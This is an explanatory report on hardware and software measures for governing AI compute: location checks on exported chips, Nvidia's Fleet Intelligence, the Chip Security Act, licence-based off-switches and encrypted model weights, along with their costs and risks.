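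The inspector may find no one to question. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, describes how smugglers usually work. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Consignments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time. The missing chips' failure to respond to location checks would not help recover them, but it could reveal the diversion early enough to stop the next shipment through the same distributor.

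### Tests, accuracy and cost

The best-known test of delay-based verification used ordinary Nvidia H100s. Transformer reports that the test succeeded, with servers rented from Google Cloud Run as landmarks, but gives no distances, number of trials or error rate. The result is good evidence that chips already on the market can take part in this kind of verification without new hardware, but Transformer's account gives no evidence that the method works when the holder tries to cheat.

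Published accuracy figures should also be read with some care. IAPS cites Ma and colleagues (2023) for a median error of less than 10 kilometres where landmarks are plentiful and well placed, but half of the errors in such a test are larger than the median. IAPS also notes that academic work on locating remote equipment mostly does not consider deliberate deception. AI Frontiers cites earlier research that achieved good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 landmarks, and suggests that a network focused on the countries where smuggling is most likely could be smaller.

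Cost estimates differ widely. IAPS says a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer attributes a second estimate to IAPS, of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. At that price, $1 million would pay for only 13 landmarks over three years, so the lower estimate is plausible only for a small network or one that uses existing machines, as the H100 demonstration did. Both estimates are still small compared with the value of the chips, since $12.5 million would buy only about 420 H100s at $30,000 each.

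How soon chipmakers could introduce the system depends on whether they need to change the hardware. Major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, according to some critics cited by Transformer. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would need only a firmware update, which he did not think would be much work. IAPS has estimated that it could take as little as six months. Both Petrie and IAPS favour the idea. An update would reach only the chips whose owners install it, which probably excludes chips that smugglers already have.

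### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this work. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as an optional tool for data-centre operators. According to TechSpot, its dashboard shows operators the health, energy efficiency and physical location of their GPUs. The software became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. The requirement for overseas neoclouds to use it followed on 30 November 2026. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) mentioned no exceptions, but CBS News reported that the requirement applied only to some overseas neoclouds.

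The tool relies on an agent, a small program that the customer installs on each server to send readings to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia, the readings cover the server, its GPUs and the connections between them, and include power, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic and faults. Nvidia also gathers anonymous data about faults from all installations to help it predict failures. The agent cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

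Nvidia says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which would exclude prompts, training data and model weights. But the readings still reveal something about how the chips are used. If thousands of GPUs in one building run close to full power for weeks, one likely explanation is a large training run. A neocloud that installs the agent therefore lets Nvidia observe some of its activity as well as check where the chips are.

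Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It supports attestation only on the newer two, with integrity checks that run daily or on demand. For an H100, the tool can report a serial number and a temperature but cannot back them with the chip's signature. This gap is significant because vendors in Shenzhen have openly sold H100s and other chips, according to a New York Times investigation cited by Transformer. The demonstration on H100s suggests that the limitation is in the service rather than the chips.

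Nvidia has not explained how the tool establishes location. Its technical post says that operators can group their servers by physical or cloud location, but gives no method for checking that the servers are there. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses telemetry and communication delays. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* says the location data comes from network telemetry and system settings, and that the software does not use GPS. Nvidia's post confirms neither account. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the November announcement gave no starting date or method for checking location during audits.

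How Fleet Intelligence determines a chip's location matters a great deal if a customer is dishonest. A location based on network addresses or server settings is only as reliable as the person who manages the server, even if the GPU's firmware has a valid signature. One based on timed, signed replies would be much more reliable. Until Nvidia says which method it uses, an outsider can reasonably treat Fleet Intelligence as a good inventory system for cooperative customers, but should be cautious about relying on it to catch smugglers.

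Nvidia's count of more than 100,000 GPUs is close to a CNAS estimate, cited by AI Frontiers, of how many controlled GPUs smugglers took into China in 2024. That estimate is uncertain, ranging from tens of thousands to a million. The two groups of chips probably overlap very little, since smugglers have no reason to enrol their chips.

Legitimate dealers do have a reason to adopt the tool. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt it if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Nvidia's planned site visits would help check the software's reports.

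### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make some check of this kind a legal condition of exporting advanced AI chips. The bill has become more flexible since lawmakers introduced it. According to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, the original version would have required location verification on covered chips before export. Transformer reports that the original deadline was 180 days after enactment.

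The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It could be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count.

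An exporter might therefore comply without any chip responding to a landmark, if the Commerce Department accepted audits or written statements instead. A written statement from a shell company that is about to disappear is weak evidence. Audits are better, though Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the bill does not require them to be random. The bill also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, which seems to favour firmware updates and inspections over new hardware.

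Companies have disagreed publicly about whether tracking is feasible, and Nvidia may have said privately that it is. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, gives Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives told him during technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. But AI Frontiers had reported in May 2025 that Nvidia considered it technically feasible to send limited data on location and configuration. The claim that tracking is infeasible became harder to defend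 after Nvidia made its own tracking tool compulsory for neoclouds, at least for customers who cooperate.

The stronger objection is commercial. Transformer describes Nvidia's worry that foreign customers will distrust chips with tracking features, and the risk that they will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters reply that verification could make the US government more willing to approve sales to countries it would otherwise consider risky. Both effects are plausible. A buyer in Malaysia, for example, may accept tracking only if it has no good alternative.

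Enforcement would also need staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would add the equivalent of ten full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress. The estimate does not mention operating landmarks or visiting data centres, so exporters would presumably have to pay for much of the checking themselves.

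Sources differ on how the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the Chip Security Act. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote on 26 March, while the bill trackers The Lobby News and CongressDocket both list a recorded vote of 42–0. The committee's own *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) gives no count. Both accounts may be right. Govly's summary of what appears to be the same meeting says that the committee approved the measures and postponed the recorded votes, so 42–0 is probably the final tally.

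Supporters of the Chip Security Act then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Bill Huizenga, the chip bill's main sponsor in the House, offered a version there. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* begins with an assessment of possible security mechanisms, in consultation with the public. By November the Senate's defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

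On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to be included in the final defence package, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the text had changed very little. As Eastland describes it, the bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Commerce Department could still accept something weaker than a timed reply from the chip. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

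## Usage licences and off-switches in chips

A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working wherever it is. An offline licence would let a supplier or regulator stop it. The licence is a signed permit, limited by time or amount of computation, and a chip designed to need one stops or slows down when the permit runs out. The issuer can therefore cut off a chip by declining to sign its next permit, without having to find the chip or send it a message.

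CNAS and the research organisation RAND described the idea in broad terms in January 2024. Petrie then worked out a minimal version that chipmakers might be able to add to existing chips through a firmware update.

### How an offline licence works

In Petrie's firmware design, a regulator decides who may run a chip, and the chip's firmware contains the regulator's public key. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and grants a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that keep the parts of a processor in step. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip then does the following:

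1. On starting up, it checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence with a valid signature, its own ID and a higher number than any licence it has already used.
3. If it finds none, it reports that it needs a licence and does no other work.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

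The example licence in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under eight days. An owner could load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions. The chip never needs an internet connection; for air-gapped chips, the owner could email the regulator a list of chip IDs and carry the licences in by hand.

Petrie chose clock cycles because they roughly track elapsed time and every AI chip can count them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget of arithmetic operations instead. A budget of cycles runs down at much the same rate whether the chip is busy or nearly idle, while a budget of operations runs down only when the chip does arithmetic. Operations are closer to what regulators care about, since laws on AI training usually set their thresholds in operations, but they are harder to count reliably.

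### What the design needs

Most of the requirements are ordinary security features, but each has to work against the chip's owner:

| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Firmware verification at start-up, known as secure boot | Keeps the owner from loading firmware that needs no licence |
| Rollback protection | Keeps the owner from going back to older, genuine firmware without the licence check |
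| Permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite | Prevents anyone from using a licence twice |
| A unique chip ID that the owner cannot change | Prevents one licence from running thousands of chips |
| Reliable meters, preferably several that the chip compares | Makes it harder to hide use |
| Attestation of the firmware version and the licences used | Shows the regulator that the chip has the new firmware and that the owner is not hoarding licences |
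| Safe custody of two private keys | The regulator's key can create licences, and the manufacturer's key can approve firmware that ignores them |

Petrie infers from Nvidia's public description of the H100 that the chip already has the first three. Nvidia does not say there how much protected memory is free, which could decide whether the scheme is practical. A chip can keep such a record in fuses, tiny links that it can burn once and never restore, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds might be unused. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 50 spare fuses and a five-year life would need licences lasting about 36 days on average. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because the design discards the rest of a licence whenever the chip powers off.

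Existing chips may also protect the scheme poorly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that Nvidia's GPUs have a broader-purpose system processor but no hardware security module, a component dedicated to guarding keys. Security academics interviewed for that report said hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to stress-test their products.

### After a licence is refused

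Refusing a licence does not stop a chip that still has time left on the last one. The computation its owner can do in the meantime is:

C = n × r × u × t

where n is the number of chips, r is the operations each can do per second, u is the share of that speed the owner achieves in practice, and t is the number of seconds left.

Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to an H100's rated speed, and achieves 40% of that. If the regulator refuses to renew the licences when they have 30 days left, the owner can still do 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 operations, or about 10²⁵, before they expire. This is roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", as Ansari explains.

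The result changes in proportion to the time left and the number of chips:

| Chips | Time left | Operations still possible | Compared with the GPT-4 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ | About 2% |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | About 12% |
| 10,000 | 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | About half |
| 10,000 | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | About one and a half times |
| 100,000 | 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | About five times |

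GPT-4 is an old point of comparison. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. After three years of fourfold growth, the largest runs would be 64 times bigger than GPT-4's, and 10²⁵ operations would be less than 1% of one. The remaining month is therefore of limited use to somebody training a new leading model from scratch, but much more useful to somebody who already has a good model and wants to adapt it or run it at full capacity during a crisis.

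Shorter licences reduce the lag, but they also give the owner less time to cope with a broken connection or an office that is slow to reply. An owner can lengthen the lag by saving up unused licences. Petrie suggests that the regulator require attested proof that the owner has used the old licences before issuing more.

Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which a chip would slow to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, instead of stopping completely. The 10,000 chips in the example would then do the work of 100 and take more than eight years to perform another 10²⁵ operations. The owner could still save files and shut down systems in an orderly way, so wrongly refusing a licence would do less damage. Petrie's firmware design has no slow mode.

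### What later designs changed

The embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025 reverses the order of the exchange. Thousands of security circuits are scattered across the chip, and each generates a 128-bit random number and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a licence for that number only. The circuit checks the signature with the public key and increases its allowance, which falls by one with each operation the circuit permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

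With this method the chip needs no record of old licences, and the owner cannot stockpile licences for numbers that the chip has not yet generated. A circuit would accept an old licence only if it happened to generate the same number again. For a million chips with 1,000 circuits each, taking two licences a day for five years, the issuer would sign about 3.65 trillion licences. The chance that a new number matches one of them is about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie's own figure is ten times higher because of a slip in the multiplication, which makes no practical difference.)

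Petrie would also build the public key into the chip's wiring instead of storing it in firmware, so that nobody could change it by mistake or on purpose. But then the regulator could not replace the key if somebody stole the matching private key. Some of the circuits would use other cryptographic methods, or none, so that a mathematical breakthrough against one method would not unlock the whole chip.

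Sending out random numbers is a problem for secretive customers, because an inspector could not tell by looking at the numbers whether they were random or encrypted secrets. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes and accepts that this may worry the operators of air-gapped data centres. With 10,000 circuits, the output would be 160 kilobytes per chip, or 1.6 gigabytes for a fleet of 10,000 chips at every renewal.

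*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the licence check in a separate guarantee processor rather than in the AI chip's own circuits. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything going in or out. A tamper-proof casing encloses both. If somebody interferes with the casing, a detection system erases the device's secrets and, optionally, burns enough fuses to ruin the AI chip. The detection system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

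A guarantee processor could apply more specific rules than a permit to run. For example, it could let a company answer customers' requests without a licence but require one for a training run above a certain size. It could also enforce an owner's commitment for a fixed period, so two rival laboratories could both commit to a limit that neither could lift early. However, the chip cannot detect how people use its results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of software that looks for weaknesses in a computer system, which performs the same computation whether the user wants to fix the weaknesses or exploit them.

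The guarantee processor might also require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it. Petrie and colleagues present this as a way to keep security and rules up to date. It would also work as a licence, because whoever signs the updates could stop every chip by withholding the next one.

Of the two hardware designs, the embedded circuits have no single point of failure, but they are spread across the whole surface of the chip with no protective boundary. Ansari thinks the guarantee processor is easier to protect physically, but notes that it is a single point of failure and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, improving the security of controls built into the AI chip could mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, which goes against the manufacturer's commercial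 interests. An early guarantee processor could avoid some of these problems by using a custom network controller to supervise a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras for physical protection.

### Three things called a kill switch

People use "kill switch" for three mechanisms that would affect an owner quite differently.

An owner can block a remote command telling a chip to stop. A permit that expires, such as an offline licence, needs no such command, and Petrie and colleagues call it the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The maker can also permanently limit a chip's features at manufacture, for example by reducing its speed or the bandwidth of its connections, which requires no messages at all. The buyer knows about this limit before paying, and a later US government cannot tighten it.

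| Mechanism | Effect of disconnecting the chip | Status for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Remote command | The command never arrives | No confirmed example in a chip on sale, and Nvidia says it builds none |
| Lapsing permit | The chip still stops when the permit runs out | Proposed, with no published prototype |
| Feature limit fixed at manufacture | None | Shipped, in chips slowed down to meet export limits |

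Some commercial products resemble licensed chips. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming GPUs in 2021, and Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler to build because it does not have to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing. Intel On Demand, which Ansari cites as a precedent, controls access to some processor features. The Gemini server also relies on a permit that can lapse, because it must stay in constant contact with Google, but a lapse stops the model and leaves the chips usable.

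Researchers have prototyped some related functions on existing hardware, including location checks on H100s and model tests that hide the model from the tester, but neither can stop a chip from working. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for firmware licensing would take three months and a sturdier version would take six. In April 2026, Ansari still classed embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Some feature limits are also only proposals. One, which began with a BIS request for comment, would restrict a chip to less than a gigabyte per second of communication outside an approved group of chips. Developers are getting better at training models over slow connections, so the limit might achieve little by the time it took effect.

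A location check can become an off-switch if the chip is designed to stop working unless it can confirm where it is. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever runs the landmark servers could then shut down a particular chip by ignoring its messages, even if the chip had never moved. They suggest hiding the chip's identity from the servers and letting it use servers run by several states, but concede that an operator could refuse to answer anonymous messages.

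### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, questioned Nvidia about alleged risks of backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had slowed the H20 down so that it could sell it in China under US export rules. The company publicly rejected the idea that summer under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Neither the questions nor the denial shows whether the H20 had a backdoor, but the episode shows that a chipmaker can lose a customer's trust over an off-switch that may not exist.

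Nvidia was also opposing American proposals for chip tracking, and supporters of the Chip Security Act used its slogan against it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page campaigning for the bill, argues that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the wording it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area.) Manufacturers would still be free to build a kill switch, and Congress could still require one later, as Bill Foster's planned licensing bill would.

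Under the clause, an exporter could comply with the bill without being able to stop any chip from working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has good grounds for saying that software for measuring a chip's location need not affect the chip's performance. It is less certain whether the clause remained in the final text of the defence package, which is unpublished.

The campaign page also addresses a comparison with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The government abandoned it after a fierce backlash. The comparison fails on privacy, since a key for signing chip licences could not decrypt anybody's data, but it is more apt on control, because in both cases a government holds a key to somebody else's equipment.

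Nvidia distinguishes hidden access from software that the owner controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as saying that such software features "are not hardware backdoors". In November 2026, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some overseas neoclouds, which lost part of that control because they could no longer decline to run it. But the program cannot change a server's settings, so Nvidia has accepted compulsory monitoring but not a compulsory off-switch.

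### A master key for every chip

Security specialists worry about any secret that affects millions of devices. If one key controls every chip, then one theft could endanger every owner.

If someone stole the regulator's private licensing key, the control would no longer work, but the thief could not use the key to stop anybody's chips. Chip owners are in more danger if the key is lost. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy, nobody could issue another licence and the chips would be permanently disabled. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, with strict physical security at each.

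A stolen firmware key is worse for owners, because a thief could make harmful firmware look genuine. Manufacturers already hold such keys for chips with secure boot, so licensing does not create this risk. But owners can now refuse a suspicious update and keep using the chip. If the chip needed regular updates to keep running, it would eventually stop working for an owner who refused them.

Splitting control among several parties is the usual reply to fears of theft. In the firmware paper, Petrie suggests requiring, for example, two thirds of a group of regulators to sign each licence. This makes theft harder, but it can also make it easier to cut off an owner. With five governments that each hold one key, the choice looks like this:

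| Signatures needed for a licence | Keys a thief must steal | Governments that must refuse to stop an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 1 | 5 |
| Three of the five | 3 | 3 |
| All five | 5 | 1 |

A regulator worried about smuggling will prefer the bottom row, while a customer worried about being cut off will prefer the top one. Petrie and colleagues allow for both arrangements, depending on whether the parties want to restrain the owners or the governments. A three-of-five rule is a reasonable compromise if the five are independent, but it gives a customer little protection if three of them are close allies that act together. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative. He says there is no prototype, and nobody has settled who could sign or what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

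### Misuse by the supplier's government

The order that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can use a supplier's power to cut customers off. Licences would extend that power to chips customers had already paid for. A government would not need to issue a public order, since delaying licence renewals would have the same effect. Ansari considers the objection to remote disablement mainly political, because many states would refuse to give another country that leverage.

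One way to reduce the leverage is to limit what a missing licence can stop. Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights, that lists the work a chip will always do. It might allow any computation on a small cluster, or allow large clusters to run particular models the authorities have already approved. A bank in Kuala Lumpur could then keep using an approved model after its licence lapsed, but could not use the same chips to train a large new one.

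The promise is valuable to the bank only if nobody can withdraw it, so mistakes in the baseline are hard to correct. If researchers later found that an approved model was dangerous, or that the rule for small clusters had a loophole, the regulator could not force owners to accept a stricter baseline.

A simpler answer is to leave out enforcement. Petrie and colleagues say that a guarantee processor that only checks claims, and cannot block anything, gives states no new coercive power. The customer would still have to accept the monitoring, and if the supplier's government found a violation, it would have to rely on sanctions or refuse future sales.

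Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be fully open source, so that outside experts can look for hidden keys or extra commands. This helps only if the chips match the published design, and a buyer would need some way to check that. Publishing the design also would not stop a government from openly misusing the system by refusing a licence for political reasons, because the published design allows it to refuse licences.

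A customer needs protection against accidents and wars that interrupt the supply of licences. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days and arranging other ways to deliver it, such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the site. Chips would then stop working within days of the supplier withholding new licences, but a country under blockade could also lose its AI computing within a week.

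### Customers who can buy elsewhere

Makers of licensed chips would ask customers to accept a risk that other chips do not carry. Petrie replies that licensing could open markets, because a government might approve sales it would otherwise prohibit. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar but more cautious argument. They think licensing is more likely to prevent new export restrictions than to end existing ones, because officials would need extremely high confidence in the controls before lifting a restriction.

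The bargain might appeal to buyers in Southeast Asia. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that on 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. As with tracking, a Malaysian company will probably accept licensing if it has no good alternative. If it can buy chips of similar speed from a Chinese maker without a licence, the American chips must be enough better or cheaper to make up for the risk of losing the use of them.

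China is a much harder market. Its regulator objected to the possibility of a backdoor in the H20, so it would have strong reason to reject a chip with a known off-switch. Petrie and colleagues also accept that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave any licensing agreement by producing chips without the controls. Licensing would therefore give a supplier the most power over customers in countries with no chip industry, and those customers have the most to lose if the supplier's government misuses that power.

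## Encrypted weights on the customer's hardware

A licence can stop a whole chip, which is more control than a developer needs to protect one model. A developer that has delivered encrypted weights can instead withhold the decryption key, which disables the model but leaves the customer's chips free for other work.

A model cannot run at a useful speed while its weights stay encrypted. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, cites a system that used it to produce only about 0.2 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes. The weights therefore must be decrypted in the part of the customer's server that confidential computing protects.

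The protected area is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, so one server can run several at once. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a confidential virtual machine is meant to work much like any other, except that its contents stay hidden from the operator. MIRI adds that earlier protected areas had little memory and needed specially written software.

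### From encryption to renewal

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how the key reaches the model. (Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.) With the addition of regular renewal, the process has six steps:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second one. The second key stays in a key service, a secured system that stores keys and decides who may use them. Only the supplier can read the weights, and it can still refuse to deliver them.
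2. The customer receives the encrypted file, which it can copy but not read. The supplier can refuse to send later versions but can no longer get this one back.
3. The customer's server starts a protected virtual machine and attests its hardware and software. The signed statement includes a new public key, and the matching private key exists only in protected memory. The customer still cannot read the weights. The supplier can refuse to approve particular hardware or software.
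4. The key service checks the statement, recovers the key to the weights, encrypts it with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only the virtual machine can decrypt the reply. Whoever runs the service can refuse to send it because the software is out of date, the customer has not paid or a government has forbidden it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, loads them into the GPUs and answers questions. A readable copy now exists in the customer's building, but the customer cannot reach it unless the protection fails. The supplier cannot take back the key it has released.
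6. When the permission runs out, the virtual machine has to attest again. If the supplier refuses to renew, the virtual machine shuts down and its readable copy disappears. The customer keeps the encrypted file.

Suppliers do not have to include renewal. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. A model delivered that way would run until the server restarted, so a customer who kept the server on might use the model for years after the supplier wanted to withdraw it. Google's 30-minute limit on lost contact prevents this.

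A key is a number and does not expire, so when the customer's permission ends, the software in the protected virtual machine has to enforce this by shutting down. The same software handles the customer's questions. The supplier needs to be sure that it keeps the weights secret, and the customer needs to be sure that it keeps the questions secret, so neither can rely on a program that the other built alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest letting both sides read the source code and compile it separately, to check that they get the same program. The software company Red Hat also argues, in *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, that attestation has to serve both sides.

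### Who runs the key service

If the supplier runs the key service, it can refuse renewal for any reason and log every release of a key. For a particularly risky model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs it. The customer depends on the supplier's network and, as the Fable 5 order showed, on the supplier's government.

A neutral party could run the service instead. For example, a trustee in Switzerland might agree to keep renewing the permission unless the customer breaks specific terms. The supplier would then have to persuade the trustee before withdrawing the model, which protects the customer against a sudden change of policy in the supplier's country.

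However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if only software rules protect the keys, any outside party running a key service can decrypt the weights once it obtains the encrypted file. The customer has that file, so the customer and the trustee could together decrypt the weights. A government with authority over both could force them to do so. The supplier could prevent this by splitting the key so that decryption requires both its half and the trustee's, but it would then regain the ability to stop the model on its own by withholding its half.

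At an air-gapped site, the key service has to be in the building. It could run inside the protected area, so the key would never leave it. The research organisation RAND effectively requires this for the most dangerous models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this is awkward to build, because some protected virtual machines have no permanent private storage and the service would have to stay switched on.

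The supplier of an air-gapped model can withdraw it only by withholding something the site still needs from outside. The supplier might bring a new permit once a year, for example, but the protected software would then need a clock that the customer could not turn back. A permanent key would remove the need for the clock and the visits, but the supplier could then no longer withdraw the model.

The time for which a model could keep running depends on the arrangement. The weekly and yearly periods are illustrative:

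| Key service | Who could stop the model | Time the model could keep running after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, with constant contact | Supplier | 30 minutes, if it follows Google's rule |
| Neutral party, with weekly renewal | Neutral party | Up to a week |
| Air-gapped site, with a yearly permit | Supplier, when the permit runs out | Up to a year |
| Air-gapped site, with a permanent key | Only the customer | No limit |

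A longer permit gives the customer more independence but leaves the supplier with less control. With the 30-minute rule, a damaged internet cable can stop a hospital's model for an afternoon. With a yearly permit, the hospital could keep using the model through a long outage or even a blockade, but the supplier could do little for months if it learned that someone was misusing the model.

A supplier is also slower to deal with security flaws when the key service is air-gapped. When somebody finds a flaw in the protected software, the key service should stop accepting that version. A connected service can do this the same day, but an air-gapped one has to wait until somebody brings it an update, and the customer decides whether to let that person in.

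The customer keeps the encrypted weights even if the supplier refuses to provide the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can store encrypted weights until a way to decrypt them appears, such as a leaked key or a mathematical breakthrough. A customer could do the same from the day of delivery. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend against using the same key for too many copies of a model, but a single leaked key would still expose the whole model to anyone with a matching file.

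### How much speed the protection costs

Confidential computing slows a server down mainly because the server has to encrypt the data that passes between its processors. In recent tests, the performance loss ranged from almost nothing to about 40%, depending on the software, the chips and the workload.

The most detailed explanation comes from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid, who work at a company called Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. With it on, the GPUs did arithmetic almost as fast, but each instruction sent to them had to cross an encrypted channel, which added about 12 microseconds. Qwen3.5-9B needed about 185 instructions for each step of its output, so a step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens a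 second to 1,179.

Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the instructions together. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 34% to 39% for Qwen3-8B with unmodified software on a single B200, an Nvidia Blackwell chip. With patched software, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, lost less than 1% in most tests and 6.5% in the worst.

Blackwell chips also encrypt the traffic between GPUs, which further reduces performance when several are used together. For MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, the loss was about 1.5% on four B200s and 3% on eight when the answers were long. With answers of 256 tokens, it rose to about 14%. The loss in training, which involves more traffic between GPUs, was 10% to 13%.

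Results on older chips are less favourable. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on a single H100 in Google's cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. With the protection on, total output fell by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. (The paper gives the falls in output as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) The larger model also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protected, so an operator who tested it only under light use might buy too few servers.

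Protection also slows a server considerably when it keeps changing models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of one H100. Output was 45% to 70% higher without the protection, so the protection reduced output by 31% to 41%. They attribute the difference mainly to encryption and decryption while loading the models. On Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid measured data entering a protected GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6. At those speeds, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200 would take 52 seconds instead of less than four. A server that keeps one model in memory has this delay only when it starts.

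Nvidia tested Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion weights, on its newer B300 chips and found performance losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. It advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 results reached that level.

| Test | Chips | Model and work | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, ten requests a second | 15% |
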